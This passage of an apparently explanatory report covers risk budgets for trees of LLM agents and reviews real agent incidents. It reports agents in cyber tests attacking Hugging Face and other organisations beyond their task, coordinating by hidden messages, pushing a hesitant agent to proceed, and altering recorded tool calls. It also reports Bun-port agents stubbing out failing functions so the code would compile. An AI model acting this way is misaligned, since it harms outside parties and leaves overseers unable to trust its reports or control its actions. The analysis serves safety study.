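A valid risk estimate can also stop being valid when conditions change. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, calibrated classifiers on one network's traffic and ran them on another's. The calibrated guarantee failed in every case, even where the classifier's top answer was still right 78% of the time. Tests in a disposable copy of the payment service could mislead an engineer in the same way if real customers' cards behave differently from the ones used in the tests.

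Wang suggests calibrating the charges separately for fixed groups of requests, or using confidence limits that stay valid as data accumulate, and auditing them under the same selection rules as in live use. Wang concedes that changed conditions or a deliberate attacker could defeat either method. An attacker is harder to guard against because past trials don't predict what the attacker will try next.

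Assigning zero risk to sandboxed agents also requires evidence. If each of 400 sandboxed agents has a 1 in 10,000 chance of escaping and causing the harm, the chance that at least one does is 3.9%. That is most of a 5% risk budget, and the governor would record none of it.

### When agents fail together

Agents in a tree often run on the same model, use the same tools and receive nearly the same task message, so one fault can affect many of them. Wang gives the example of a shared defect that exists with probability γ and always causes harm. The chance of harm is then at least γ, however safe each agent is otherwise. With γ at 1% and R_A at 0.6, lowering p from 0.005 to 0.00001 reduces the chance of harm only from 2.2% to slightly above 1%.

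Wang answers that the budget theorem allows any kind of dependence, and that the reproduction number is a diagnostic, not a literal description of deployed agents. The first point is correct, but each charge then has to include the chance of a shared defect, and trials of one agent at a time may not reveal how large that chance is.

Dependence doesn't always raise the chance of at least one harm. Li works through a case with two steps that each fail 5% of the time:

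| | Independent | Correlation of 0.298 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one step fails | 9.75% | 8.33% |
| Both steps fail | 0.25% | 1.67% |

Correlated failures happen together, so harm occurs less often but is worse when it does. This slightly helps an operator who wants no harm at all, but it seriously weakens checks placed one after another, because a harmful action gets through only when all of them fail, and correlation makes that more likely. Two checks that each miss 5% of harmful actions would together miss 0.25% if they were independent, but with this correlation they miss nearly seven times as many.

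Using a different model for the second check may not help much. In Li's experiments on intrusion detection, two different models' errors were about as correlated as those of one model used twice, because some cases were hard for every model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do this more often. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models picked the same wrong option 87% of the time when they got a question wrong. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of that test's questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. A fixed rule in the deploy server is probably a more independent second check than another language model.

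One agent's failure can also cause another's. In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) found that agents did harm in 0% to 5% of normal tasks, but in 40% to 95% of tasks where they had to continue another agent's unsafe work. The researchers planted that work, so the figures don't measure how often it would arise naturally.

The arrangement of the agents also matters. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked separately and nobody checked their results before combining them, compared with 4.4-fold under a central coordinator. These were task errors, and most such errors harm nobody, but the difference suggests that p for an agent can change with the tree around it. A charge measured on a single agent may therefore be too low for the same agent in a tree.

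### Tests on real models

All the numerical results in Wang's paper come from equations or simulated candidates, and Wang says they don't estimate the safety of deployed agents. Wang proposes a test in disposable coding environments and simulated banking tasks that would compare activation charging with spawn charging and with unrestricted spawning, using the same amount of computing for each. The main measures would be the rate of catastrophic actions and the share of useful tasks completed. Wang discloses using OpenAI's Codex to help with the proofs and the numerical study. The union-bound proof is short enough to check by hand, and the figures for the three values of R_A follow from the equation above.

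The nearest evidence from real models is in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026), which sets one risk budget for all the steps in a single agent's workflow. Before each step, the system samples several possible outcomes and scores the danger of each with fixed rules and a language model. It combines the scores, giving the worst outcomes the most weight, and compares the result with the remaining budget. If the step would exceed the budget, the system goes back and tries another action. After repeated failures, it stops with a safe reply.

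Across four models, the average success rate of indirect prompt injection fell from 48.6% without a defence to 29.7% with one. Removing only the budget reduced safety more than removing any other single part of the system. With GPT-5.2, for example, it raised the attack rate from 42.25% to 73.5%.

This supports the idea of one budget for a whole job, but it doesn't test Wang's guarantee. The system charges danger scores against a budget of about 20 points, which doesn't limit the probability of harm. It also charges for every step, including harmless ones, and the tests involved no trees of agents. An attack rate of 29.7% is still far too high for an agent with a deploy credential.

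### The risk budget for the payment repair

Without tools lists, all 405 agents in the payment repair can deploy. At p = 0.005, the formula for independent agents gives an 86.9% chance of harm. That figure shows how much the company would be relying on no agent ever trying to deploy. It isn't a forecast, because the 400 agents that each read one log file aren't independent (they share a model and a task message) and have no reason to deploy anything. With the lists in place and the push route closed, only the rollout agent can deploy, and it can't start further agents, so R_A below it is zero.

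Suppose the company sets a risk budget of 0.03 for "faulty code handles customers' payments" and subtracts 0.01 for each deployment. The log reader and the patch writer can produce as many candidate patches as the company will pay for, because a patch uses none of the risk budget until the rollout agent deploys it. Each deployment uses a third of the budget, including a retry after a failed deployment.

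Rolling back to the previous version is also a deployment, so if the tree has used its whole budget on new patches, the governor will block the rollback and the faulty code will keep running. The company should reserve 0.01 from the budget that the rollout agent can use only for a rollback. The rest allows two attempts at the repair.

The company probably can't show that 0.01 is a valid charge, because that would take about 300 independent, harmless trial deployments under conditions like those of the live service. Without that evidence, the budget is only a limit of two new releases and one rollback per repair. This limit doesn't guarantee that the risk stays within 3%, but the deploy server can enforce it by counting releases and rollbacks.

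## What agents in use have done with tool access

Companies that run models can study the tool calls their customers' agents request. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is a large study of this kind, and most of the work it describes is ordinary. It can't show what happened as a result of a call, which is found only in accounts of particular projects and incidents.

### Nearly a million tool calls

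Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through its interface for developers in late 2025 and early 2026. Its researchers couldn't inspect the calls by hand, for privacy reasons, so Claude rated each one using its context, such as the agent's standing instructions and the earlier conversation. According to these ratings:

- 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer
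- 80% came from agents that seemed to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval
- 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way

Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering. No other field made up more than a few percent.

Claude also scored each call for risk and autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10, then grouped similar calls. A high autonomy score means the agent seemed to work independently instead of following explicit instructions.

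| Group of calls | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Writing disguised code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |

Anthropic believes that many of the calls in groups like the first one were security tests, and it can't determine whether anyone carried out the trades. The low risk score for trading would be strange if the money were real, because a trader usually can't undo a completed trade. Anthropic recommends using the scores to compare groups, not as measurements of risk.

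### Why 0.8% can be a large number

In this sample, 0.8% is about 8,000 calls. At that rate, a service handling 10 million calls a day would carry out 80,000 irreversible actions daily.

The percentage also depends on how much an agent reads before it acts. An agent that opens 20 files and then sends an email has made one irreversible call in 21, or 4.8%. If it opens 999 files before sending the same email, the percentage is 0.1%. Long jobs with many file edits contribute the most calls to the sample, which probably lowers the average.

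For the same reason, the share of jobs with an irreversible call could be far higher than 0.8%. If every job took 50 calls and none had more than one irreversible call, 40% of jobs would have one.

The three percentages don't show how many irreversible calls went ahead without a person. If people were involved in those calls as often as in the rest, about 2,200 of the 8,000 (27%) would have gone ahead without one. The number would be lower if people supervise irreversible calls more closely. Anthropic also found that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so the true share of calls with a person involved is probably below 73%.

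The 0.8% figure suggests that irreversible calls are uncommon, but it is not a precise rate, because even a small error rate can greatly distort the count of a rare category. If Claude wrongly labelled 0.5% of the reversible calls as irreversible, about 5,000 of the 8,000 calls it labelled irreversible would actually be reversible. Claude may also have missed some irreversible calls, such as a push that starts a release when nothing in the conversation mentions the release system.

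### What a sample of single calls leaves out

Anthropic has no reliable way to link separate requests from its developer customers into one session. It therefore can't tell from this sample whether a call came from a first agent or a subagent, or whether that agent worked alone or in a tree of 400. A customer's software might also send the result to a person for review later without Anthropic knowing.

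The sample ends before June 2026, when Claude Code first let subagents start other subagents. Customers may have built their own recursive systems before then, but the study can't identify them. It also leaves out groups with too few calls or customers, so the published groups could be missing an unusual and dangerous use.

### How people supervise longer jobs

People seem to supervise complicated work less closely. In the same sample, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

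Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code because it makes the product. The median stretch of uninterrupted work lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of stretches grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. More capable models and parallel subagents can finish the same work sooner, so these times are only a rough measure of how independently agents work.

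New users approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic suggests that as users gain experience, they move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

Interrupting an agent works well for code edits, which a user can stop and reverse. It does little for emails or payments, which may go through before the user has read about them. Interruptions therefore don't make up for automatic approval of irreversible calls.

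Claude Code stopped to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 11% of its pauses were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

### The Bun port

Bun is a program for running JavaScript, and Claude Code runs on it. In May 2026, Bun's creator, Sumner, used Claude Code to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the work in detail. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs Sumner, who used a pre-release Anthropic model, so this is not an independent test.

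The translation took 11 days and about 50 workflows, which are scripts that start agents in a loop. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each, 64 in total. In a typical loop:

1. One agent translated a file or fixed an error.
2. Two other agents looked for mistakes. They received only the change, without the first agent's reasoning.
3. Another agent applied their corrections.

Sumner supervised this alone. He spent most of the 11 days reading outputs. When he found a recurring problem, he had Claude change the workflow instead of fixing the code by hand. He estimates that the work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices and would have taken three engineers a year.

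#### Agents that disrupted each other

About two minutes into the first full run, one agent ran a Git command that sets unfinished changes aside, another brought set-aside changes back, and then one ran a command that discards all uncommitted work. Such commands can make sense for an agent working alone, but these agents shared one copy of the code.

Separate copies for all the agents would have filled the disk, so Sumner divided the work among four copies, each shared by 16 agents, and added an instruction not to use those commands. The instruction was enough in this case, but a permission rule would have been more dependable.

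Some of Bun's tests use up memory, disk space or network connections on purpose. Sumner set hard limits on memory and processor use for these tests because instructions to the agents weren't enough. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

The agents also took one goal too literally. When Sumner asked for all the code to compile, some substituted placeholders for functions that had errors. He changed the reviewers' instructions so they would reject long comments excusing a workaround, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

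#### The release

The agents committed and pushed their work to a separate branch. Sumner merged it himself on 14 May, after the full test suite had passed on all six platforms and he had checked that the tests were running. The merge didn't release anything. On 17 June, Anthropic released a version of Claude Code that runs on the new Bun. Willison (2026) confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy of Claude Code.

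The test suite makes more than a million checks, yet Sumner lists 19 known regressions, faults the old version didn't have. One came from a line of code that the Rust compiler keeps in debug builds but removes from release builds. As a result, page updates in Bun's development server worked in debug builds but failed for some projects in release builds. Sumner's team has fixed all 19 regressions, and users can usually go back to an older version of Bun, but neither step recovers work that a fault has already interrupted.

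Claude wrote the workflows for the port at Sumner's request, and the workflows started one layer of agents. Sumner's account doesn't mention any of those agents starting others.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The largest known unauthorised action by agents took place in July 2026, during an OpenAI test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program and retrieve hidden text. (Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for developers.) OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It had meant to keep the agents off the internet and, in this test, away from each other.

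METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety, also investigated the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for each other and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

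#### Delegation without spawning

OpenAI had started these agents as separate runs, each in its own sandbox, but they began to divide the work much as a parent agent divides it among subagents. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to others, about a tenth of all assignments sent while it was active. The agents that accepted these assignments often passed parts of them on to other agents. METR checked 30 randomly chosen agents and found that nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

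OpenAI trains some models to delegate through an approved tool for starting subagents. It found rare cases during training in which agents without that tool still found ways to collaborate. OpenAI believes these agents had generalised from training with the tool. If so, removing the tool doesn't remove a model's tendency to delegate.

Agents also shared access through messages. One agent found 14 Hugging Face user credentials left exposed on the internet and posted them for the others. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that after one agent worked out how to get files from a Hugging Face server, hundreds of agents were using its method within hours.

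Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was probably outside their task. One agent paused for this reason, and another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Neither agent had authority to approve an attack. OpenAI concludes that agents didn't consistently distrust goals from other agents.

#### Why the agents attacked

Many of the agents had tasks that may be impossible to solve. The benchmark has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed were among those 198.

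The agents quickly worked out the hidden text for their tasks without solving the tasks. But they had read the public paper on the benchmark and wrongly concluded that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained the text. OpenAI's version of the program made no such check. METR found that the main motive for the attack was to learn how the scoring worked.

#### What left, and what OpenAI could undo

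According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's live servers, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They copied some private data into public datasets, including a 16 MB archive they had encrypted. They also changed a private repository and proposed merging the change, but the proposal was closed without a merge or release.

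Hugging Face had replaced two of the stolen credentials before OpenAI contacted it. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created on its own systems and began rebuilding the affected machines. Anyone could have downloaded the private rows while they were public, though the encrypted archive is much less useful to a stranger.

The agents went from one server to administrator-level access on several groups of servers in under 13 hours. OpenAI didn't connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, nine days after the agents first ran commands on a Hugging Face server. It had continued the work despite earlier warnings. On 27 June, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were leaving each other messages, and decided to let the run continue.

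#### How far the findings apply

METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. The transcripts were so long that the team relied heavily on other AI agents to analyse them, which it describes as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although METR says that any important removal is marked with a note.

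The transcripts weren't a fully reliable record either. In about 7% of them, agents had made at least one recorded tool call differ from the command that ran. All the examples METR found were small trials, and Greenblatt writes that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. An investigator should still compare the transcript with a log the agents can't change.

The conditions were also far from ordinary use. The task was hacking, some safeguards were off, and most of the activity came from an unreleased model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. Greenblatt attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says its production safeguards would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. The outside investigators didn't assess how well OpenAI's safeguards work, because their agreement with the company excluded that question.

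### The package and two other breaches

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Six runs, across three incidents, had led to unauthorised access to the live systems of three organisations. PBS reports that the models were Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model, and that the earliest incidents dated from April.

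The models were given a fictional scenario in which they had to find a secret on another machine. The targets were real, though the task described invented ones. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic normally adds, but Anthropic says they had their usual safety training.

In one incident, Claude published a malicious Python package. SecurityWeek's *Prompted by OpenAI Disclosure, Anthropic Finds Its Own Models Hacked 3 Organizations* reports that the package compromised the systems of a security company that installed it.

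Anthropic began its review on 23 July, stopped all its cyber evaluations that day and identified the three incidents by the next day. It notified the organisations on 27 July, roughly three months after the first incidents. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so checking a few hundred random transcripts would almost certainly have missed them.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

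The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident between 25 and 28 July. Agents were trying to solve a cyber security challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs they took action against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers disabled.

Scientific American describes cases of agents sending malicious files to real people, planting hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding systems, and leaving behind accounts and materials that later agents could reuse. In one case, Mythos 5 tried to get a volunteer software maintainer to accept its code, but the maintainer rejected it. AISI called this its clearest example of sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour toward a real person without a specific instruction.

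AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they reached the internet without breaking out of a sandbox. Only their understanding of the task kept them out of other people's systems.

AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), the attempts were unsuccessful and there was no known harm.

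One run in 12 led to unauthorised action in AISI's test, and one in 23,500 did in Anthropic's review. The rates aren't comparable because AISI ran one kind of task with open internet access, while Anthropic counted every run in which a model could have reached the internet. AISI's rate also depended heavily on the model, since two of the seven models caused all 19 actions.

### Spawning, tools and effects in each case

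| Case | How the agents were related | What they acted with | What left or went live | What someone could undo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | Scripts started one layer of agents. No known recursion. | Shell commands, edits and pushes. A person merged. | A new version of Bun, used in Claude Code | The version, but not work lost to its faults |
| Hugging Face | Separate parallel runs that assigned each other work. No known recursion. | Shell commands and network access | Credentials, private data and four code repositories | The credentials and accounts, but not copies of the data |
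| Anthropic's package | A test run. No known spawning. | Package publishing | Code that ran on a security company's systems | The listing, but not what the code did |
| Anthropic's other two breaches | Separate test runs. No known spawning. | Network access | Unauthorised access to two organisations' live systems | The access, but not what the models had read |
| AISI's tests | Separate test runs. No known spawning. | Messages, online accounts and proposed code | Malicious files and hidden instructions | The accounts, but not files that people had received |

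Subagents that started their own subagents played no known part in any of these cases. This is weak evidence that recursion is safe, because Claude Code had offered it for only a few weeks by July 2026, and four of the five rows come from security tests in which the agents mostly worked alone.

The break-in shows that a large group of agents can cause harm without forming a tree. Limits on spawn depth or on the number of agents in a tree wouldn't have applied, because each of the 1,200 agents was the first in its own run. Stopping one agent didn't necessarily end its work either. The agent that started the message exchange passed its research to another with the same task and a larger budget.

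Molly Wang's reproduction number would not have shown the spread either. It is the number of authority-bearing child agents that an agent starts, and these agents had started none, so it would have been zero while credentials passed from one agent to hundreds. An operator using it should count every agent that gains authority from another, whether by spawning or by message.

### The payment repair compared with these cases

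Deploying fixes to live web applications is one of the groups in Anthropic's study, so the payment repair is a realistic job. If the repair's 405 agents make 4,000 tool calls and the rollout agent deploys once, only 0.025% of the calls are irreversible, far below the average of 0.8%. But that one call determines which code handles every customer's payment, so the company should count deployments per repair rather than the share of calls that are irreversible.

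The Hugging Face case is also a reason to check where the 400 agents that each read a log file can write. If they share a folder or an internal service, they can pass text to each other without a messaging tool. Giving them read-only access to the logs and letting them send reports only to the log reader avoids this.

If the parent starts three patch writers in one copy of the code, there is a more ordinary risk that one will discard another's unfinished work, as happened in the Bun port. The company should run its payment tests on the exact build the rollout agent will deploy, because a fault like the one in Bun's development server may not appear in a debugging build.
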